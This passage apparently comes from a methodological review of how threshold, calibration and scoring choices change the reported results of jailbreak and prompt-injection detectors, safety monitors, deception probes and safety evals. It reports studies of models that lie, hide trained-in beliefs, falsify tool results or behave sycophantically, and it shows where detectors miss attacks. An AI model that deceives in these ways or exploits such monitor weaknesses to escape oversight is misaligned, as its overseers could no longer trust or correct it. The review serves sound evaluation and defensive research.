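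### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues ran the most thorough of these tests. They evaluated four jailbreak detectors that use signals inside a language model. MTK compares a prompt's path through the model's layers with the paths of known harmless and malicious prompts. GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect uses hidden states, and a linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. For comparison, they added a filter based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is. They tested all five on four open chat models and twelve families of published jailbreaks. None of the jailbreaks were written with these detectors in mind.

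They first set each threshold for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, the curated set of instructions. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's FPR stayed near 5%, so there was hardly any optimism. On 500 prompts from ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts, its FPR rose to the 11.6% to 27.2% reported earlier. Nearly all of the excess over 5% is transfer gap. The linear probe, GradSafe and the perplexity filter also exceeded 5% on all four models. HiddenDetect exceeded it on three, but its FPR on Mistral was only 2.6%, so a transfer gap can also make a detector flag too few prompts. On WildChat, a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 detector-model combinations exceeded 5%.

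The thresholds were too low because Dolly prompts get lower scores than real users' prompts do. The harmless text used to build MTK and the linear probe included other Dolly prompts. This plausibly explains the gap for those two detectors, because the calibration prompts resembled that text more than real traffic did. A developer could easily make this mistake without choosing anything after seeing the results.

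Tehabsim and colleagues then set new thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested them on different prompts. MTK's FPR was now between 3.2% and 5.4%. The table shows how this changed detection on Llama-2, measured as the average TPR over the twelve families. This average gives a family of 19 prompts the same weight as one of 500.

| Detector on Llama-2 | FPR on real users, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught | FPR on real users, ToxicChat threshold | Attacks caught |
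| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% |

Recalibration didn't make the detectors worse. The linear probe's original threshold, which gave the 95.4% detection rate, already flagged a fifth of real users' harmless prompts. Reporting 95.4% alongside the 5% false positive rate measured on Dolly would pair two correct figures that the probe never achieves together in use.

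The choice of threshold can change a published result substantially. MTK's developers reported that it caught 95% of one attack family on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues got almost the same result with the Dolly threshold, where MTK caught 39 of 42 prompts (93%), but with the ToxicChat threshold it caught only 18 (43%).

### Eleven harmless prompts

Even after recalibration on the right source, accepting a few more false alarms can greatly change the detection rate, and averages hide this. In the jump described earlier, MTK went from catching 11.4% of one attack family on Llama-2 to catching all of it, while its FPR on 500 harmless prompts rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, or from 27 false alarms to 38. An evaluator who accepted the eleven extra false alarms could therefore have reported catching all 500 attacks instead of 57.

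Even with 1,000 calibration prompts, rather than the 200 in the earlier calculation, chance alone can put the true FPR anywhere from about 3.7% to 6.4%. This variation affects careful and careless evaluators alike and is as likely to lower the TPR as to raise it, so it is distinct from both optimism and a transfer gap. But it lets a careless evaluator pick the threshold that gives the better result, since thresholds at either end of that range would look reasonable afterwards.

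All of that family's prompts used the same request, which might have explained the low detection rate, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a version with 850 different requests. At the 5% threshold, MTK caught 11.2% of them, almost the same as before. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.2% of the original family, and this rate was much less sensitive to small changes in the threshold.

### Random seeds and reference prompts

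MTK also depends on a random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. The seed determines which 1,600 reference prompts MTK compares new prompts with, which attack prompts go into the test, and the random parts of MTK's scoring model. MTK's developers released one seed for each language model. Tehabsim and colleagues ran other seeds and ranked the runs by average AUROC. Among 50 runs, the released seed came second for Llama-2 and first for Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna.

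If the developers had picked the seeds at random, ranks that good would turn up about once in three million tries. Tehabsim and colleagues decline to infer why the developers used those seeds, and the ranks alone can't show the reason. Picking the seeds with the best test results would produce such ranks, but so might picking them on separate validation data that resembled the test. If the developers used the test results, the published results are too optimistic, because a seed can score well partly by producing an easy sample of attacks.

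Average AUROC changed little between seeds, so the choice of seed can't have inflated it much. Detection of single families varied much more. On Mistral, the TPR for the family described above ranged from 0% to 100% across seeds, with a median of 30%, and the released seed gave 100%. The range was still 0% to 100% when Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only the reference prompts and held everything else fixed.

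They also deliberately changed the reference prompts. On Llama-3, replacing 200 malicious reference prompts with ones resembling that family raised its TPR from 0.2% to 100% and lowered the average for the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, a similar replacement lowered the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Even with a perfectly calibrated threshold, a developer who picks reference data after seeing which families the detector misses can raise the TPR for those families while lowering it for others.

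### Optimism and transfer gap in other classifiers

*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) makes the two errors easiest to separate. It uses as safety classifiers models that read both images and text, and sets each threshold on the training part of the UnsafeBench benchmark to keep the false positive rate (FPR) at or below 5%.

| Classifier | Target FPR | New data, same benchmark | Different benchmark |
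| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One selected prompt | 5% | 5.1% | 19.5% |
| Average over several prompts | 5% | 6.0% | 17.4% |

Optimism accounts for roughly one point or less, and the transfer gap accounts for 11 to 14 points. Optimism may be slightly larger than the table shows, because tied scores kept at least one model's FPR on the training data well below 5%.

Transfer gaps can be much worse than this. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) carried thresholds meant to give a 5% FPR between two data sets, in 16 configurations for each of two models. The FPR missed the study's criterion in 9 configurations for one model and 11 for the other, with highest rates of 79.5% and 67.3%. New thresholds set on the second data set's harmless cases met the criterion every time. The study warns that this result describes the cases it observed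 and doesn't guarantee the FPR on future ones, so the recalibrated figures may be somewhat optimistic.

Confidence thresholds fixed on development data can also behave differently on new data. *UniGuard* (2026) tests a filter that decides a case if it is confident enough and otherwise passes it to a human or a stronger model. The threshold let the filter decide at least 80% of cases in the development data. On three unseen benchmarks, a version without special training for confidence decided only 34%, 41% and 42% of cases. Its F1 on those cases was still high because they were the easy ones. A version trained to give better-calibrated confidence decided about three quarters of the cases, which suggests that developers can reduce some transfer gaps by changing the classifier.

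Calibration data can also come from several plausible sources, and picking one is a researcher degree of freedom. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for a 1% FPR on each of four sources of harmless text and applied them to the same jailbreak prompts. The detector ProtectAI-v2 missed 13.6%, 14.1%, 58.1% or 94.7% of the prompts, depending on the source. A paper could accurately describe any of these four thresholds as set for a 1% FPR on harmless text, without using any attacks.

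Biswas's table also compares carried-over thresholds with ones re-tuned to a 1% FPR on the new source. For ProtectAI-v2 on jailbreak prompts, re-tuning raised the share of attacks missed only slightly, from 13.6% to 14.1%. For Prompt-Guard-2 on harmful instructions planted in documents, the share rose from 21.7% to 68.3%. The old threshold had caught more of these attacks only because it was lower, so it also flagged more than 1% of the harmless documents. Readers therefore need the FPR on the new data to interpret the TPR of a carried-over threshold.

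### One threshold for sixteen benchmarks

Developers of prompt-injection detectors often tune a separate threshold for each benchmark. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) instead used a single threshold to test their own detector, Gate, on 16 public benchmarks totaling 12,111 prompts. They chose the threshold with the highest F1 among those with a pooled false positive rate (FPR) of at most 1%. At that threshold, Gate caught 95.4% of attacks. Without the 1% limit, the best threshold would have caught 98.9%, at an FPR of 4.2%.

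The paper gives two accounts of which data were used to choose the threshold. In one passage, the threshold comes from a search over the same predictions that produce the headline result. In another, it comes from separate validation data that include none of the rows used for scoring. The difference probably matters little here, because the search sets only one threshold and the data include roughly 3,300 harmless prompts.

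How Goehausen and Sousa split the data matters more. They divided the prompts at random into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so every benchmark appeared in both training and testing. The 95.4% therefore estimates performance on new prompts from the same 16 benchmarks and does not reflect any drop on unfamiliar benchmarks. They also trained versions that each left out one benchmark, and the F1 on one of the omitted benchmarks was well below the average.

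In a separate stability check, Goehausen and Sousa picked the threshold with the highest F1 in each of the five rounds. The five thresholds were 0.20, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65, while the F1 scores all lay between 98.5% and 98.7%. They describe the thresholds as tightly clustered, but only the scores are, because F1 has the flat peak described earlier.

Goehausen and Sousa drop the single threshold when they compare Gate with rival detectors. If a competitor has published its false positive rate (FPR) on a benchmark, they adjust Gate's threshold to match that FPR on the same benchmark, then compare the results. They choose the new threshold using the same rows on which they score Gate, which they acknowledge is double-dipping and slightly overstates F1.

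On one benchmark, BIPIA, the procedure reversed the ranking of Gate and its best competitor. With the single threshold, Gate had an F1 of 80.2%, against the competitor's 88.0%. With the threshold matched to the competitor's FPR of 0.0%, Gate scored 91.9%. The comparison used only 125 prompts. If half of them were harmless, a threshold just above the highest harmless score would have a true FPR of about 1.6% on average, and correcting for that would lower the F1 by only about a point. Overfitting the threshold to these prompts therefore explains little of the 11.7-point improvement. Most of it comes from giving Gate a threshold suited to that one benchmark, which a deployed filter with a single threshold wouldn't have.

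Selective reporting also affects these comparisons. For competitors other than Lakera Guard, the main table shows a matched comparison only if matching improves Gate's score, and omits it if every possible match would lower the score. Goehausen and Sousa disclose this rule in the notes. It doesn't affect Gate's rankings, which they calculate at the single threshold, but a reader who looks only at the matched figures will see only improvements in Gate's result.

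Goehausen and Sousa make a fair point about Lakera, whose marketing gives a false positive rate of 0.1–0.2% at best. Lakera measured this on its own benchmark, after tuning the calibration for each customer. Third parties measured 12.4% and 17.4% on two public sets of harmless prompts. Goehausen and Sousa have an interest in the comparison, and they use both sets to test for excessive flagging, so ordinary traffic would probably give lower rates. Still, the gap is so wide that a buyer would learn little from the advertised figure without knowing which prompts it was measured on.

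A common FPR also matters when an evaluator compares one monitor with two. Two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless prompts can together flag up to 2%, so the pair may catch more attacks just because it flags more prompts. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that a pair of monitors that seemed better than a single monitor lost its advantage when the two setups were compared at the same 1% FPR.

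### Deception probes

A deception probe reads a model's activations and scores how likely it is that the model is lying. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) set their probe's threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on harmless conversations unrelated to deception. Setting a threshold only on harmless cases avoids inflating the true positive rate, because the threshold isn't tuned to the deceptive cases. The false positive rate could still exceed 1% in other settings, because honest answers given under pressure might score higher than ordinary conversation does.

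*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the original result of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues as a TPR of at least 96% at a 1% FPR. When Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code that calibrated the threshold, and correcting it lowered the TPR to 73.2%. The drop of at least 22.8 points came from the code rather than from optimism or a transfer gap, so a sound plan for setting a threshold can still be implemented incorrectly. Other researchers could find the problem only because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had released their code.

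Cooney and colleagues also tested lie detectors on models trained to hide a belief or behaviour, after checking in the models' written reasoning that they held the hidden belief. They report balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and one minus FPR, which is 0.50 for guessing. For detectors that read activations or output probabilities, the median was 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the original model to lie, and 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, so it could have fallen because the scores no longer separated lies from honest answers, or because they shifted relative to the threshold, which recalibration could fix.

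*AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe meant to detect falsification by AI agents using tools. With the threshold set on neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. Choosing the 2% rate over the 1% rate after seeing these results would triple the headline detection rate.

The FPR here is per turn, while the TPR is per run. If one flagged turn is enough to flag a run, and false alarms are independent across turns, then at an FPR of 2% per turn, 18% of harmless ten-turn runs would be flagged.

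### Naming the data that chose the threshold

Readers can distinguish optimism from a transfer gap only if they know which data the researchers used to set the threshold. Some papers report this but still leave doubts about the result.

Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, say they calibrated their jailbreak detector's threshold of 0.65 on a validation set. They report an F1 of 0.92 on 50 prompts that a language model wrote for them. But they also used those prompts to compare versions of the detector and guide its design, so the F1 may be inflated regardless of how they chose the threshold. They acknowledge that the test was a feasibility probe, too small for claims of statistical significance, and that information may have leaked into it.

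A separate test used 200 prompts from a public benchmark. One of the detector's three networks scored 0.87 on the 50 prompts and 0.667 on the 200. If half of the 200 were attacks, a filter that flagged everything would also score 0.667. The two sets come from different sources, so the 20-point drop combines optimism in the first score with a transfer gap, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

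In *SelfGuard*, Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026) also say they chose the threshold on a validation split, for a detector that reads images and text together. In an appendix, they report its performance at five thresholds and describe 0.45, which has the highest F1, as a balanced choice. The results at all five thresholds are exactly consistent with a set of 218 attacks and 218 harmless inputs, and they describe a test set of that size elsewhere in the paper. The FPRs below are calculated from those numbers.

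| Threshold | F1 | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.85 | 100% | 34% |
| 0.35 | 0.92 | 100% | 17% |
| 0.40 | 0.93 | 98% | 14% |
| 0.45 | 0.93 | 92% | 5.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.81 | 69% | 0.9% |

If the table does come from test data, recommending 0.45 based on it is a post hoc choice, whatever threshold the main results used. This would inflate F1 only slightly, because F1 is nearly the same from 0.35 to 0.45. Jing and colleagues conclude that the detector isn't overly sensitive to the threshold, which is true of F1 in that range. But the FPR falls from 17% to 5.5% over the same range, a difference users would notice.

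Another way to avoid picking a threshold is to use each classifier's own yes-or-no answer. Hu did this in *Safety-Flag* with six general-purpose language models and four dedicated safety classifiers, on about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks. This keeps a threshold search from inflating the results, but the classifiers have very different operating points. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%.

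With errors that far apart, a ranking depends heavily on how much weight the evaluator gives each kind. The default answer still depends on which letters stand for "flag" and "do not flag", which is an arbitrary choice. When Hu swapped the letters, over-flagging became under-flagging, or the reverse, in 4 of 12 tests. Hu released every model's confidence scores, so other researchers can compare most of the models at the same false positive rate.

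### Whether AUROC avoids the problem

An evaluator could avoid some of these problems by reporting AUROC, which needs no threshold. Nobody can inflate an AUROC by searching for a threshold, and it uses every score in the test, so it is less noisy than a TPR that depends on a few harmless prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues aimed for a 1% FPR, the rate they measured on 500 harmless prompts varied from 0.4% to 2.0% between detectors, or from 2 to 10 false alarms.

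AUROC is a poor indicator of performance at low FPRs. On Llama-2, MTK had AUROCs of 0.936, 0.942 and 0.944 on three families of attacks. At a single threshold, with an FPR of 5.4%, it caught 77%, 11% and 80% of them, respectively. If harmful and harmless scores followed normal distributions of equal width, the second family's AUROC of 0.942 would imply a TPR of about 72% at a 5% FPR, but that family's actual scores were bunched just below the threshold.

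The detector with the higher AUROC may also not be the one a developer would want. On Llama-3, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.962 and the linear probe 0.938. At the 5% false-alarm target, MTK caught 74% of attacks and the probe caught 68%. At the 1% target, however, the probe caught 42% and MTK caught 17%. A company that could tolerate only 1% false alarms would therefore choose the wrong detector if it went by AUROC or by the TPR at 5%.

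Gao's monitors show a milder version of the problem. The two that failed the 80% requirement had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. Gao's certified thresholds include a safety margin, which might have caused the failures, so Gao also tried ordinary thresholds without that margin for the monitor that predicted refusals. At the 10% budget, the monitor caught 81%, enough to meet the requirement, but its FPR was 11.4%, over the budget. At the 5% budget, it caught 75% and would still have failed. Using more of the data for calibration didn't help either.

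Some classifiers can barely be tuned to a low false positive rate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons in writing before giving a verdict were almost exactly zero or one, so moving the threshold between those extremes changes very few verdicts. At a 1% false positive rate, the guard's true positive rate fell to about a tenth of its usual value.

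AUROC doesn't remove the evaluator's other choices either. The released MTK seeds ranked first or second by AUROC, so if the developers did choose them after seeing the results, reporting AUROC didn't guard against that selection. As the biometric example showed, AUROC also doesn't measure how much worse a threshold performs on new data than on the data used to set it.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues propose a compromise between ordinary AUROC and the TPR at a single FPR. They consider the first unreliable at low FPRs and the second too noisy, so they plot TPR against the logarithm of FPR, from 0.1% to 10%, and measure the area under that curve. Half of the result then depends on FPRs between 0.1% and 1%, a range that contributes less than 1% of an ordinary AUROC.

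For the hypothetical classifier with four headlines, the ordinary AUROC is about 0.96, while the log-scale version, scaled so that a perfect classifier scores 1, is about 0.68. The log-scale score is a better guide to how the classifier would perform as a filter, but it depends on the range chosen. Starting the range at 1% instead of 0.1% would raise the score to 0.82, so an evaluator who picks the range after seeing the curve can still influence the result.

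The same range of FPRs also corresponds to different thresholds on different data. Cunningham and colleagues expect FPRs on their harmless test prompts to be well above those on ordinary traffic, because many of the prompts are borderline cases. Fixing the range, or a few FPRs, in advance prevents an evaluator from choosing whichever suits the result. The developer still has to measure the FPR on actual users' prompts to learn how often the classifier will wrongly flag them.

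## Safety evals scored in more than one way

A safety classifier gives each input a score, and its developer picks a threshold. In a safety eval, the evaluator must first create the score by deciding which questions to ask a model, what form its answers may take, who judges them, how bad an answer must be to count as unsafe, and how to combine thousands of verdicts. Several research teams have rescored the same model answers in different ways. Measured safety sometimes changed by more than 20 percentage points and sometimes by less than one.

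### From an answer to a score

Vaccaro lists 31 choices that researchers can make when running experiments on AI agents and sorts them into seven categories, from selecting the agent to reporting the results. The table shows how the choices most relevant here apply to safety evals.

| Category | Choice in a safety eval | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | Answer format | Options to pick from, or free text |
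| Experimental design | Items | Whether harmful requests include requests for copyrighted text |
| Experimental design | Number of attempts | One answer per question, or ten |
| Response processing | Judge | A keyword rule, or a language model with instructions |
| Response processing | Unreadable answers | Count them as unsafe, drop them or ask again |
| Analysis | Cutoff | "Unsafe" means 4 or more on a five-point scale |
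| Analysis | Pooling | Weight each question equally, or each benchmark |

Some of these choices change what the eval measures. If each attempt at an attack has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 40% in ten attempts and 99.4% in 100. The 5% figure applies to a casual attacker who tries once, and the 99.4% figure to a persistent one. Both figures are correct, and collecting more data won't remove the difference between them.

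Other choices make the result look better without changing what is measured. An evaluator might run the single-attempt test five times and report the lowest attack rate, but a new run will usually give a higher one. But a developer can also mislead people by choosing what to measure after seeing the results. New data won't expose this, because the figure will replicate. Readers can only ask whether the reason for the choice would have been equally good before the results were known.

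Vaccaro's 2,430 anchoring experiments come from combining nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Changing the outlier rule only re-analyses the same answers, while changing any of the others produces a different experiment.

### Six models, four benchmarks and a two-point margin

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined more of these choices than most studies. It tested whether safety scores still hold when a model runs inside a scaffold, a program that calls the model several times to do one task. Six models answered each question directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first one's draft. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers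 them separately and combines the results.

The questions came from four benchmarks: BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), a set of sycophancy questions, and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and kept 60,112 after excluding 2,696, mostly because a provider had served the wrong version of Gemini.

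Gringras also preregistered an equivalence margin of ±2 percentage points, considering this the smallest difference that might affect a decision to deploy. A scaffold would count as equivalent to direct prompting if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within that margin. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered pooled safety by 0.8 points. Both differences were statistically significant, but both intervals fell within the margin. Map-reduce lowered safety by 7.3 points. None of the three would have qualified with a margin of one point, so it matters that Gringras fixed the margin in advance.

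### Sycophancy items that tested something else

Gringras originally planned to use 500 "sycophancy" items from a collection that Anthropic researchers had generated with a language model. The items turned out to come from a category about models' knowledge of themselves, with questions such as whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. A wrong answer to such a question is a factual error and doesn't show sycophancy.

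Gringras noticed the error after collecting some of the data and filed an addendum to the preregistration. In the replacement items, a user expresses an opinion and then asks the model for its own view. The old items stayed in the study as a non-safety control. In a smaller test that included both sets, models answered 77% of the old items correctly but gave a non-sycophantic answer to only 34% of the new ones. If Gringras had kept labeling the old items as a test of sycophancy, the models would have seemed far more resistant to it than they were.

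Gringras explains the switch in the introduction, the benchmark descriptions and the data set overview, but doesn't include it in the list of nine deviations from the preregistration, where a reader checking for changes would look first. The correction was clearly right, and it made the models look worse. Still, one of the study's confirmed predictions, that the multi-agent scaffold would reduce sycophancy, depends on the replacement items.

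### Multiple choice or free text

Gringras suspected that map-reduce had lowered scores partly by removing the answer options. The options were present in 75 of 150 questions that entered the scaffold, but the separate calls that worked on parts of a question almost never received them. Gringras therefore ran a second experiment, which he labels exploratory although he froze its design before collecting data. Five models answered 220 questions, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.

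| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple choice | Free text | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (the old "sycophancy" items) | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety benchmarks, measured safety was about 5 to 20 points higher in free text than in multiple choice. The format also changed which model scored best on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 led in multiple choice, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus led in free text, with 75.0% against 60.0%. Either developer could have claimed the lead by reporting only the format in which its model scored higher.

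Part of the gap may come from the scoring. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the free-text answers and may have been more lenient. Another model audited 30 of the free-text BBQ verdicts and found none too lenient, but no human re-scored the answers blind. The format probably also changes what the eval measures, because only the multiple-choice version shows the model the sycophantic answer. A developer whose users type open questions has a good reason to prefer free text, and could give that reason before seeing any scores.

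In a test on only BBQ and TruthfulQA, restoring the answer options in map-reduce recovered 40% to 91% of the lost safety for four models, but none for Llama 4. For those four models, much of the apparent loss on these benchmarks therefore came from changing the question they saw.

### A keyword rule that changed four findings

Responses to XSTest and OR-Bench are free text, so a scorer has to decide whether each one is a refusal. The preregistration specified a language model as the judge, but an earlier version of the paper used a keyword rule that looks for typical refusal phrases. Across 11,622 responses, the two methods had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.35, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

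Gringras then compared five exploratory findings under both methods. The keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. Under the other method, a 28.6-point fall in three-way agreement disappeared, and a 14.2-point softening by DeepSeek on borderline requests became a 3.6-point shift in the opposite direction. The share of intermediate calls that seemed to leak information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%. A division of the models into three types held up only for clear-cut requests. The fifth finding survived, with map-reduce reducing over-refusal by 13.7 points instead of 15.3.

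Five findings from one study can't establish a general error rate for keyword rules, and the model judge also makes errors. A second judge agreed with it on 94.7% of 3,451 comparisons, but in a smaller check with a third judge, kappa on this benchmark was only 0.49.

### The same answers under other judges

Benchmarks often come with their own scorers. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five benchmarks whose harm categories all derive from AI companies' usage policies. They collected one answer per prompt from each of 13 open models, then scored every answer with all five benchmarks' scorers. The table shows the results for prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

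| Scorer | What it treats as unsafe | Unsafe rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | An answer that raises ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of harmful compliance | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

The scorers apply different definitions of "unsafe", so 97% and 12% can both be right. They also use different judge models, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the definition from that of the judge. Across all the benchmarks, swapping the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than swapping the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 15.5 points against 9.9). This held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the difference suggestive. The safest and least safe models kept roughly the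 same ranks under every scorer compared, but one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine places.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) held the definition of harm fixed and varied only the judge's instructions. Six models answered the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers using 12 differently written prompts. The last column adds a hypothetical pass mark, under which a model passes if fewer than 10% of its answers are judged harmful.

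| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Prompts under which it passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 0 of 12 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 2 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 3 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 6 of 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 12 of 12 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 12 of 12 |

The models' ranking was much more stable than their rates. GLM-5, for instance, looked safer than Sonnet under only two of the 12 prompts. The wording of a judge's prompt is therefore a bigger problem for testing models against a fixed threshold than for ranking them, provided that the same judge and prompt are used for every model.

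Most of the variation in scores came from rewording a prompt without changing its method. Zhang's third wording usually gave the harshest scores, for no obvious reason. An evaluator who picked the most lenient wording after seeing the results would get a flattering score, and would probably get a similar one on new requests because the wording would still be lenient. Holding out test data therefore doesn't help. Human labels would help, but Zhang had none and so doesn't say which prompt is the most accurate.

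The choice of items also matters. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, and their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points between judge prompts, while no other category's rate moved by more than 5.4. People disagree about whether paraphrasing a protected text is harmful, and an evaluator who left those requests out would find that the judge prompt's wording mattered much less.

Measurements of a model's reasoning can also depend on the scoring method. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) scored 10,276 cases in which something had influenced a model's answer, to see whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the influence. The acknowledgment rate was 74.4% with a keyword detector, 82.6% with the same detector plus model judges, and 69.7% with a separate, stricter judge.

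### When the judge hardly matters

Other studies swapped judges and found almost no change. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a second judge re-graded nine models' stored answers to cybersecurity benchmarks and agreed with the first on 99.6% of verdicts. No model's score moved by more than 0.22 points. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests how well models recognise and respond to physical risks, re-scored five models with two other judges. The largest change was 1.5 points, and only models that had scored within 1.9 points of each other changed places. *Pander Score* (2026), a measure of sycophancy, ranked the models in the same order under different judges, except where models were statistically tied.

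Agreement probably depends partly on how much a judge has to decide. The *EmbodiSafety* judges had reference answers and fixed criteria, and some of the cybersecurity questions were true-or-false. Judges who must apply a written safety policy have more room to differ. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), pairs of judges agreed on only 63% to 88% of identical items. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers, flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts.

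### Conclusions that depend on the labelling model

Evaluators often use a judge's labels in a statistical test, for example to check whether a new model is more sycophantic than the old one. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this leads to wrong conclusions in social science. They had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks, such as classifying the ideology of party manifestos, using several prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with the models' labels and once with human or otherwise known labels.

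Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, counting missed effects, false effects and effects in the wrong direction. For the smallest models, the rate was about 50%, hardly better than the 53% from random labels. Of the differences that were not significant under the reference labels, 26% became significant under GPT-4o's labels.

By choosing among combinations of model and prompt, a researcher who wanted a particular answer could find a statistically significant difference for 94.4% of hypotheses where no real difference existed. This high rate partly reflects the number of combinations, which was at least 90 per task. At the usual 5% false-positive rate, 90 independent tries would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. But when Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, a false positive was still available for 69.7% of these hypotheses,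 and a reviewer would see nothing odd about the choice of any of those models.

The reference conclusions depend on whether a p-value falls below 0.05, so changing a few labels can flip a borderline result. Errors were most common near that threshold. Using human labels alone kept false positives to around 10% with 100 labels, but a sample that small will miss many real differences.

### Cutoffs and sudden jumps

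Many judges give a grade, so the evaluator needs a cutoff. The cutoff matters more when more grades lie near it. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, HEx-PHI's grades for its own prompts clustered at the two ends of the five-point scale, so moving the cutoff from 4 to 3 would probably reclassify few answers. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewording the policy barely changed the ranking of items but moved 2.9% to 7.4% of them across the pass/fail line, which is enough to decide a close comparison.

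A strict cutoff can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step task right with probability p, and the evaluator gives credit only if all ten are right, so the score is p¹⁰. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this reasoning in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to explain why larger language models seemed to acquire some abilities abruptly. When they re-scored arithmetic answers by how many symbols were wrong, instead of requiring an exact match, the jumps became smooth curves.

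The choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. In 2024, Du, Zeng and colleagues found that on some tasks models stayed at chance level until their training loss fell below a certain point, even under smooth metrics. Partial credit and exact match also measure different things. Exact match is the relevant score for someone worried that a model could complete a dangerous ten-step procedure, but partial credit gives earlier warning.

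### Unreadable answers

Models sometimes give answers that the scoring program can't read. Gringras reports each multiple-choice result twice, once counting these answers as unsafe and once leaving them out.

| Model and scaffold | Unreadable | Change in safety, counted as unsafe | Change in safety, left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6, map-reduce | 5.7% | −14.7 | −10.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, map-reduce | 1.1% | −23.1 | −25.0 |
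| Gemini 3 Pro, ReAct | 3.4% | −1.6 | +0.6 |

For Gemini, whether ReAct appears to reduce safety or improve it depends on how unreadable answers are scored. Counting them as unsafe makes sense for a product that has to return a usable answer, while excluding them better measures the model's judgment. The evaluation setup may have caused some of these failures. A configuration error limited all answers through one provider to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), and 3.0% of Gemini's multiple-choice answers through that provider were unreadable, compared with 0.6% through the others.

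Reading the wrong part of an answer can distort a score more. Llama 4 tends to discuss several options before choosing one. When Gringras's program took the last option mentioned instead of the first, the model's accuracy in one BBQ test rose from 76.7% to 93.0%.

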